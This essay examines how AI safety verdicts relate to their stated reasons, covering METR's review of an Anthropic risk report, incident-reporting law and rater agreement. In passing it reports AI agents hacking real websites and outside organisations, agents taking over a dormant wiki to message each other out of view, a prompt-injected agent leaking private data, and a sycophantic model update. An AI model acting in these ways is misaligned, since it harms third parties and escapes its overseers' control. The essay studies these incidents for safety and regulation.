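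| Anthropic must report more fully if it becomes less confident | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR agreed with the premise about the model's abilities and with the conclusion about catastrophe, but was uncertain about the step between them. A single score for the report would have hidden this.

The scores for information come from an updated version of the review, in which METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. In the original review, METR counted the missing answer as a significant issue. METR recommends using the original because it covers the report as Anthropic first published it.

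The scores for rigour partly depend on the verdict. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. An argument with a large gap can therefore avoid that label if other evidence supports its conclusion. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate.

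### Where METR's own confidence came from

METR agreed with the risk report that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed mainly because of two other pieces of evidence. Its own tests had measured the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and the public had been using the model for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

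Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material meaningful but still thought it needed outside evidence.

Some of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. METR's agreement is good support for the verdict as of May, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February.

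The absence of public reports is also stronger evidence in some fields than in others. If a model began to automate AI research, the first signs would probably appear inside an AI company, and outsiders might not hear about them for months. METR's tests and Anthropic's internal records are more useful evidence in that case.

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage. METR and an internal team reviewed the report, and both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk while doubting some of the argument and evidence. Mowshowitz took a related view of the February release in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), judging that the decision was right but that the process behind it was "breaking down".

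### A few experts on biological weapons

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed this capability threshold.

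Their main complaint was that the finding depended too heavily on the opinions of a few experts. Some exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Expert judgement is a sensible way to assess strategy and originality, which automated tests measure poorly, but with only three experts, one who is unusually sceptical or generous can change the result.

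The shift towards experts has the same cause as Anthropic's shift towards a staff survey. As models exceed the thresholds on automatically graded question sets, developers have to rely more on people's impressions. These question sets once supplied much of the evidence on biological risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they made up about 40% of the relevant tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

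The reviewers also suspected that one of the remaining automated tests, an RNA design task, understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. A larger allowance might not have changed the result, but Anthropic could have tested this by plotting the score against the compute used.

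The Mythos reviewers' agreement is weaker support for the verdict than METR's. METR had its own measurements of Opus 4.6, while the reviewers worked from evidence Anthropic had published. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from that evidence, but couldn't check whether the experts' reports were accurate or complete. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the weapons finding, although it had given outsiders early access to test other risks.

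### Verdicts and arguments in August

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict although it thought its argument still held. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means roughly that a model acts in ways its developers would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

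According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent security incidents had made it less certain. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites on three of them. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar problems at OpenAI.

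This response was reasonable, because a company whose monitoring has missed something important should be less confident in arguments that rely on that monitoring, even if it can't say which step is wrong. But readers can no longer work out the published rating from the published argument.

The argument has a more formal structure than before. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic used this structure only for misalignment, not for automated R&D or weapons. Mowshowitz lists eight main claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The claims depend on one another, and Anthropic accepts that many of the others would fail if that one were false.

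Mowshowitz also points out that the eight claims are inconsistent with the conclusion that the overall risk is "very low". One of them is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the conclusion would be wrong even if every claim were true. Reviewers can find this sort of mistake only if the developer sets out its claims separately.

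He accepted several of the claims but not the full case, and was inclined to rate the overall risk as "medium". The report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. That can be a sound inference, because a weak argument is some evidence against the conclusion if the developer would have published a strong one had it existed.

For automated R&D, the August report addressed some of the gaps METR had found, though Anthropic may have made the changes for its own reasons. The threshold is now a doubling in the pace of AI progress due to automation, which would catch acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic also looked at several other fields, including robotics and biotechnology, but the evidence was thin, and the robotics estimate came from one interview.

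It also added a new test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The best model, an unreleased one called Model 2, scored 62.8%, well below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would represent a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Unlike the survey, this test has answers that someone can check. But the 85% threshold is a judgement, and diagnosing known problems is only part of a researcher's job.

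Anthropic became less certain of its risk assessment despite better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

The August report also revealed a false assumption behind an earlier verdict. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed filters that block dangerous replies among its protections. The Next Web reports that the filters were off for chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating to "low". A reviewer could have checked every step of the February argument without finding the error, because only the company could verify that the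 filters were on.

### Reviews of other developers

Claim-by-claim reviews like METR's seem to be rare outside Anthropic. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents working inside these companies could operate outside the companies' control, rather than checking each developer's case. Such an assessment can produce a reliable verdict without showing whether the developer's reasons are sound.

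The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. A high grade for testing is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that a particular conclusion follows from the tests.

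### Independent evidence or shared assumptions

When a developer and a reviewer reach the same verdict for different reasons, their agreement may be strong evidence for it, because two separate arguments support it. The evidence may be weaker than it looks if both arguments rest on the same assumption.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $D$ mean that a model is dangerous, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reassuring results. If the results are independent once we know whether the model is dangerous, then

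$$\frac{P(D \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\bar{D} \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\bar{D})} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar{D})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid \bar{D})}$$

where $\bar{D}$ means that the model is not dangerous.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing. A staff survey would be reassuring 90% of the time for a harmless model and 60% of the time for a dangerous one, so a reassuring survey lowers the chance of danger only to 6.9%. An outside test would be reassuring 90% of the time for a harmless model and 10% of the time for a dangerous one. If that test is also reassuring, the chance falls to 0.8%. If a reviewer instead rereads the survey and agrees with it, the chance stays at 6.9%, however many reviewers do the same.

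Suppose that one dangerous model in five would look harmless on every available test, perhaps because it recognises tests or because no tester manages to draw out its abilities. The chance that the model is dangerous then cannot fall below about 2%, even if it passes a hundred tests by a hundred different teams.

METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 is only partly independent of Anthropic's argument. METR ran its own tests and also relied on months of public use, which is very different evidence from a staff survey, so its agreement makes it considerably more likely that the model couldn't automate AI research. But the verdict covers R&D "in any domain", and METR didn't investigate the proxy assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. For those fields, its agreement depends more on the lack of public reports and on an assumption it shares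 with Anthropic.

METR and Anthropic weren't entirely separate. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. In future, METR wants to limit such rights to redacting sensitive information. METR also says AI companies give it free access to their models for research. It still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some reason to think these ties didn't decide its verdict.

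Reviewers often have to rely on the same evidence as the developer, because only the developer has the internal records. For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR combined its own measurements with unpublished material from Anthropic. Readers then need to keep track of where each piece of evidence came from. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's testing was "consistent with this assessment". If METR's results helped Anthropic reach that rating, a reader who treats the rating and the tests as independent reasons for confidence will count the tests twice.

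## Which decisions can rest on the verdict alone

People often have to act on a safety verdict before anyone has checked the reasons for it. Suppose a model fails a safety test and nobody knows why. If every plausible cause would justify delaying the release, the developer can delay it now and look for the cause later.

### The same-action test

A decision can rest on the verdict alone when the best action is the same under every explanation the evidence hasn't ruled out. If the best action depends on the explanation, knowing which one is correct has some value, although the decision may still have to go ahead without that knowledge.

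The answer depends on the decision, so one "unsafe" label can be enough for one person and useless to another.

| Decision | Is the verdict enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | Usually | Any violation justifies blocking it |
| Holding a release | Usually, for a while | A delay prevents harm from any cause, but its cost grows |
| Choosing a repair | Rarely | Different causes need different repairs |
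| Extending a result to a new model or use | Rarely | The reason for the result may not apply there |
| Ranking causes for funding or regulation | No | The ranking is made of cause labels |
| Assigning liability | It depends on the law | Some rules require proof of fault and others don't |

Blocking the clinic chatbot's reply is right whether the problem is the leaked diagnosis or the dosing advice. But the test relies on the verdict being correct. If the grader may have made a mistake, the harm done by blocking a safe reply matters too. That harm is usually small, but it could be large if the user is asking what to do about an overdose.

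Holding a release can fail the test when an older model is already in use. If the older model has the same flaw, holding the new one protects nobody, and users miss any improvements it would have brought.

The right repair usually depends on the cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest two repairs for the agent that leaked private data after reading hidden instructions on a web page. One is to screen its inputs better, and the other is to block it from sites known to contain malicious text. If both are easy, it makes sense to do both without deciding which failure mattered more. Some repairs work for many causes. OpenAI couldn't say which change had made its GPT-4o update so flattering, but restoring the previous version would undo every change.

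Extending a result to a new setting is harder because the reason for it has to hold there too. A phone agent that passes because it can't find the right button may fail once it learns to use the phone. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 rested partly on months of public use of that model, which is much weaker evidence about its successor.

What a court must establish depends on the liability rule. In the case of the school weapons detector, a rule that makes sellers pay for harm from defective products would require proof of a defect, but not of who was careless. Under a negligence rule, the court would have to determine whether the seller had exaggerated the detector's accuracy or the school had failed to check the alert, because that could change who has to pay. Under either rule, the student would have to prove both the harm and its link to the defendant.

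### What knowing the cause is worth

Suppose a model fails a test because of either a missing filter or a flaw in its training, and the two are equally likely. The developer can hold the release, or add a filter and release the model. Adding the filter solves the problem only if the missing filter caused it.

| Action | Cost if a filter is missing | Cost if training is flawed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
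| Hold the release | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add a filter and release | 2 | 100 | 51 |

Without knowing the cause, the developer should hold the release. If it knew the cause, it would add the filter half the time and hold the release the other half, for an average cost of 6. Knowing the cause therefore saves 4 on average, so the developer should spend at most 4 on an investigation that is certain to find it.

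Most investigations are less certain. Suppose the cause label is right with probability $r$, whichever cause is the true one. When the label says "missing filter", adding a filter and releasing the model has an average cost of

$$2r + 100(1-r)$$

This is below 10 only if $r$ is above 90/98, or about 92%. If the label is less accurate than that, the developer should ignore it and hold the release. Following a label that is right 80% of the time would raise the average cost to 15.8. A label that is right 95% of the time is worth following but saves only 1.55, well under half of what certainty would save.

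More generally, if holding costs $H$, the repair costs $F$ when it addresses the true cause, and a mistaken release costs $L$, the label has to be right with probability

$$r^* = \frac{L-H}{L-F}$$

The table shows how this threshold moves when the repair costs 2.

| Cost of holding | Cost of a mistaken release | Label must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 92% |
| 30 | 100 | 71% |
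| 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 56% |

The developer will be less willing to rely on a cause label if delay does little harm or a mistake would be disastrous, and more willing if delay does a lot of harm. If each month of delay counts as a loss of 10 and the developer expects the investigation to take six months, the total loss from waiting would be 60. Adding the filter and releasing the model has an expected loss of 51, so it would be the better choice even without a label.

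The threshold also depends on how common each cause is. If past failures suggest an 80% chance that a filter is missing, the label needs to be right only 74% of the time. If the chance is 20%, it needs to be right about 98% of the time.

The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Mistaking a training flaw for a missing filter causes a loss of 100, while the opposite mistake only causes an unnecessary delay. Suppose a cautious investigator recognises 60% of missing filters but mistakes only 2% of training flaws for them. The investigator's labels are right 79% of the time, yet following them saves 1.5 on average, almost as much as following the label that was right 95% of the time.

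Agreement figures can show that labels fall short of such a threshold. When only one cause is correct and two raters choose different causes, at least one of them is wrong. The coders in Jiao and colleagues' study probably chose the same failure mode about 73% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most about 86.5%. That wouldn't be enough for the developer in the example if errors in both directions were equally likely. But the coders had many failure modes to choose from, and would probably agree more often if they had only two.

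### How wrong labels distort counts by cause

Someone deciding which causes deserve the most funding or regulation needs to know how common each one is. Mistakes about individual incidents don't necessarily cancel out in the totals.

Suppose a database contains 1,000 real incidents. Flaws in the model caused 200 of them, and failures in how people deployed it caused the other 800. Labellers identify the cause correctly 80% of the time for both kinds.

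| Cause | True number | Labelled correctly | Wrongly added from the other cause | Number in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | 200 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Deployment failure | 800 | 640 | 40 | 680 |

The database has the right number of incidents, but it overstates the number caused by model flaws by 60%. Model flaws are the rarer cause, so there are more incidents to mislabel as model flaws than there are model flaws to mislabel as something else. An agency that divides its budget in proportion to these counts will spend 32% of it on model flaws instead of 20%.

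The same errors also make trends look smaller. If the true number of model flaws doubles to 400 the next year while the total stays at 1,000, the database will show 440, an increase of only about 38%.

In these examples, deployment failures still come out as the more common cause. But the order can reverse if labellers misidentify one cause much more often than the other. Suppose malicious tools caused 600 incidents and malicious users caused 400. If labellers correctly identify 95% of the user incidents but only half of the tool incidents, and assign each one they get wrong to the other cause, they will count 680 incidents caused by users and 320 caused by tools.

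Researchers who know the error rates can correct the counts. Let $q$ be the share of incidents labelled as model flaws, $s$ the share of real model flaws that get this label, and $f$ the share of other incidents that wrongly get it. The true share is then

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the first example this gives (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20%, which is correct. But if researchers believe that $f$ is 15% when it is 20%, they will get 26%. To estimate the error rates, they need a sample of incidents with known causes, and those may be unusually easy cases.

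### What reporting rules require

Most of the main reporting rules let a company report an incident before it has established the cause in detail. The rules differ in how much the company must know about the cause to decide whether the event is reportable.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The deadline for most incidents is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of them, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

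The provider therefore has to judge whether its system led to the harm, but it can work out how later. Its first report can be incomplete. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification, often before the investigation ends.

The start date is less clear. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 a European Union law known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment doesn't name Article 73 among the postponed rules, but a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little practical effect until the definition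 applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats the reporting duty as starting on the later dates.

The page also lists the European Commission's guidance on Article 73 as a draft, although the Act required it by August 2025. The guidance covers how to assess causality, so providers still lack a final official explanation of "reasonable likelihood".

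Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that this part of the Act has applied since August 2025 and that the Omnibus didn't postpone it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of their global turnover.

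Developers can meet this duty by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires more detail about causes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code must describe the chain of events and include a root cause analysis. They must send the first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

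Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's signatories must also describe and justify their criteria for accepting risk, estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind those estimates. A company can report an incident without knowing its cause, but it needs an argument before it can accept a risk. This difference makes sense because a decision to release a model assumes that test results will hold for new users and conditions.

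California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes the cause part of the definition. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

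A developer has to report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A death doesn't automatically count under this definition. If a model's ordinary mistake kills one person, the developer may have nothing to report, but it would have to report the same death if it followed a loss of control. Two people who agree about the harm could therefore disagree about whether the law applies. Under the clause on deception, an event can count before anyone is harmed, but the developer has to judge that the model's behaviour was deceptive and that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

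The amended version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version relied on the amount of harm, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The amendment made the duty depend more on judgements about causes, but also extended it to much smaller harms.

The OECD's reporting framework is a common standard rather than a law. Sidhu and colleagues report that it includes detailed questions about causes from the start. Reporters say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can describe failures in the data, model or wider system. By contrast, the Commission's early reports need to cover only what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive root causes are left to the final report.

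| Rule | What makes an incident reportable | What the reporter must know about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm | A likely link to the system at first, then an investigation |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving an advanced model | A root cause analysis, with updates and a final report |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | One of four listed events | Enough to tell whether the event is on the list |
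| OECD framework | Harm that AI led to directly or indirectly | Direct or contributing cause, with more specific categories |

### When people agree on the reason but not the harm

A 2026 case exposed a gap in rules that depend on harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used the site to message each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI called it misalignment, but nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

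OpenAI had therefore given reasons for an incident that lacked the usual verdict. Under the Code, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour with no concrete consequences. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. A Commission spokesperson said such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about planned measures, which is difficult for a company that doesn't yet know the cause.

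Even "serious" can be hard to apply. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

People can also agree about what happened but disagree about whether a rule covers it. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for more information after their agents hacked outside organisations. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, but legal experts disputed whether the EU AI Act applied. One difficulty is that the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack on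 the AI platform Hugging Face was an internal one it had never released.

### Acting before anyone agrees on the cause

The main argument for acting early is that harm can continue while people argue about its cause. In some cases, such as the companion-chatbot death, they may never agree. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so if a rule required agreement on the cause before action, the developer could postpone action by disclosing little.

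*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) applies this reasoning to threats to national security. A government agency would first coordinate an emergency response, if necessary, to contain the threat. It would then have the power to investigate the incident and require AI companies to improve their security and safety procedures.

Early reporting is also easier if a report doesn't imply guilt. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This lets a company report the harm without conceding a cause that someone might use against it in court, though the report could still help a claimant find evidence.

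There are good reasons to insist on an explanation eventually. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, testing safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. An insurer might set a rough price from the frequency and size of past harms alone, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know what went wrong.

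Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. Retraining a model may stop the harm but prevent anyone from examining the version that caused it. Article 73 bars providers from altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless they inform the authorities first. Switching a system off usually carries less of this risk, provided someone preserves the model and its logs.

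A company that must name a root cause within two days will often have to guess, and other people may later treat the guess as a finding. The Commission reduces this risk by asking for a likely cause first and a definitive one later, as long as anyone counting incidents by cause uses the final reports.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists as a contested question whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. The cost example suggests that the answer should depend on the action. With those costs, a chance of just over 8% that training is to blame justifies holding the release, while releasing the model with a filter requires about 92% confidence that a filter is enough. If the model were a medical assistant that patients urgently needed, holding it might cost 60 instead of 10, and the developer could release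 it with a filter at only 41% confidence.

The verdict alone can therefore justify a temporary hold, but a long one needs a reason. Regulators could let emergency holds expire unless someone justifies renewing them, but a developer that has the logs could then wait out the deadline without explaining the failure. If a hold instead lasts until the developer explains the failure, the developer has a reason to investigate, but it may lose months of sales if nobody can find the cause. Requiring an explanation is probably better when the developer has most of the evidence, and letting holds expire is probably better when the regulator has equal access to it.

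## Ways to make recorded reasons more dependable

A developer that must explain a failure before releasing a model needs a better reason than most graders and incident coders write down. Teams can improve the form used to record reasons, tighten its definitions, or infer a rater's rules from past verdicts. They can also rerun the failed case without the suspected cause, which is the only one of these methods that directly tests what caused the failure.

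### Recording several reasons and how sure they are

Forms with room for only one reason can make raters seem to disagree when they don't, so it helps to ask for a yes or no on every rule. The two graders of the clinic chatbot's reply could then each record both the leak and the dosing advice. Each rule also needs a "not checked" option, so that a blank isn't mistaken for a "no".

MIT is considering having a model score the relevance of all seven risk domains for each incident in its tracker, instead of picking one. But every extra judgement gives raters another chance to disagree.

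Raters can also record how sure they are. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page uses two marks, "known" for a cause that almost certainly contributed to the failure and "potential" for one that probably did. Neither mark fits a cause that is only possible, so an annotator who thinks there is a 30% chance that a cause contributed has to leave it out or overstate it. Annotators also attach the passages that support a label. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors can later upgrade or downgrade the mark.

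Including potential failures as well as known ones can change which causes look most common. "Distributional bias", which roughly means skewed training data, is a known failure in 39 incidents, the fourth-highest count, and a potential failure in another 25. Counting both moves it to second place, so anyone ranking causes should publish both counts.

A mark such as "known" is still only the annotator's opinion. The best check would be to see how often causes marked "known" still hold up when better evidence comes out.

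### Keeping the original disagreement

When raters settle their differences by discussion, the published labels can look more certain than they are. Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of AI agents, marks one decisive step in each run, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Annotators initially disagreed on about 20% of cases before agreeing on a label for each.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine cases, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

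Uncertain labels can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o picked it in 44% and 24%. Across all 29 cases, GPT-5 matched about 31% of the labels and GPT-4o about 34%, so GPT-5 looks slightly worse overall despite doing better on the clear cases. The sample is small, and the reviewers noticed that some labels were uncertain while comparing them with the models' answers, which may have drawn their attention to cases where the two differed.

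Keeping the original ratings takes almost no effort and makes it possible to publish agreement separately for the verdict, the harm and the cause. Readers can then see which of the three they can use, as they can with METR's separate scores for a risk report's argument and conclusion.

### What a form leaves out

Some raters have reasons that the listed options don't cover. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate about 50 images each from a set of 1,000 generated by AI. People chose reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotyping, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments.

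One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Twenty-eight people ticked "violent", but several commented that the paint could pass for blood. The same box covers images of violence and images that people might mistake for violence, but a caption could help only with the second kind.

Other people objected to a distorted face or to the request behind an image rather than the image itself. Nudity seemed to crowd out other concerns, such as stereotypes. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest asking for primary and secondary labels and asking separately about image quality.

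Forms can lose some of what people mean, but comments have problems too. They are also stated reasons, so people may make them up after the fact. They are hard to compare, and they accompanied only 16.8% of the ratings, with a third of the raters writing none. It probably makes sense to use comments to find reasons the form has no box for, add those boxes, and then measure agreement on the revised form.

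### Longer definitions

When raters read a vague rule in different ways, they need a clearer rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) defines each category of harm at great length. Its definition of harassment has more than 300 lines of required elements, decision rules, exclusions and examples. Raters judge separately whether someone tried to cause harm and whether harmful material appears, so they can't confuse a dangerous request with a dangerous reply.

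Models from different companies label the same conversations using the same definition, to find gaps in it. Where the models disagree, an AI traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change, and the models label the conversations again.

The researchers then compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 conversations from a red-teaming benchmark. All six used the same definitions. The table shows how often each trio was unanimous about harmful intent.

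| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Non-violent crime | 69.9% | 91.6% |
| Hate speech | 97.7% | 98.7% |

Only non-violent crime shows a large gap, and part of it may come from how people approached the task. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models. People often filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, and didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. The models judged each category separately. Having people judge each category separately too would show how much of the gap remains.

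People also flagged things that sounded alarming but fell outside the definition, such as death threats with no identifiable target. Better training might help, but annotators would need retraining whenever the definition changed.

The long definitions also reduced disagreement between models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 1.0 when they used the long definition.

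That comparison probably overstates the gain. The long definition excludes hostility towards an AI and fiction without a real target, so fewer conversations count as harassment. If two models each flag only 2 conversations in 1,000, their verdicts can differ on at most 4, however unreliable the models are.

Long definitions can also create new conflicts. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories, and an audit of a sample found that they were mostly citing different provisions of the same document, such as one that covers the presence of slurs and another that exempts educational material. The unanimity figures measure only agreement on labels, so models that chose the same label may have relied on different provisions.

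### Tuning and testing on the same incidents

MIT used a similar method to improve its instructions for classifying incidents under the EU AI Act. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the human consensus, and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together, and the combined version worked best.

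All of this used the same ten incidents, so the new instructions may fit those incidents too closely, and the best version may also have been lucky. Suppose six versions of the instructions are equally good and each leads a model to the right answer 60% of the time. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one version scored 8 or more out of 10 would be about 67%. The actual chance is lower because different versions tend to get the same incidents right or wrong. MIT plans to check the new instructions on incidents it has held back.

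### Consistent models can share errors

Definitions that make models agree don't necessarily make them right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

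The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The three judges had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also made ten judges by prompting five smaller open models in two ways each. Those ten had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in another task. All nine of its judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

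Taking a majority vote of the three leading models did not improve accuracy on a dataset of safety comparisons. The vote was right 68% of the time, while the models were right 71% of the time on average.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose 4 of every 100 reference answers are wrong and each judge disagrees with 8 of the 100. If the judges all answer those 4 correctly, they will share half of their apparent errors. Wrong reference answers make up a larger share of an accurate judge's apparent errors, because an accurate judge makes fewer real ones.

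The danger with a long definition is that every model may fill a gap in it the same way. The models will then agree, so nobody will look at that passage. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal mistakes the judges share.

### Inferring a rater's rules from past verdicts

Researchers can find patterns in raters' verdicts even if the raters don't know their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues build an Annotator Policy Model, a simple rule that predicts one rater's verdicts from what a text mentions.

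The first step is to build a list of concepts. GPT-4o reads texts from a safety dataset and lists words and phrases relevant to safety. Software then removes near-duplicates and groups related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". The final list has 483 concepts.

Software then gives each text about ten tags on average. The tags record only what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful, so that differences between raters' rules reflect how each rater treats the same content.

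Next comes a separate rule for each rater. One version gives every concept a weight and predicts "unsafe" when

$$b + \sum_j w_j c_j > 0, \qquad w_j \geq 0$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the text contains concept $j$ and 0 otherwise. The starting value $b$ is negative, so a text counts as safe until enough concepts suggest harm. Another version uses combinations, such as "unsafe if the text mentions both a weapon and instructions".

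These rules are easy to read, but they can't represent exceptions. None of their weights is negative, so mentioning a novel can't make talk of weapons count as safer. A rater who makes an exception for fiction will therefore look less consistent than they are.

The researchers' reported accuracy of above 80% holds for only some raters. With the weighted rules, accuracy for five LLM raters was 73% to 82% on one dataset and 74% to 79% on another. The combination rules were about as accurate, but on the second dataset they caught only 48% to 62% of the texts each rater had called unsafe, so they can't fully explain the raters' verdicts.

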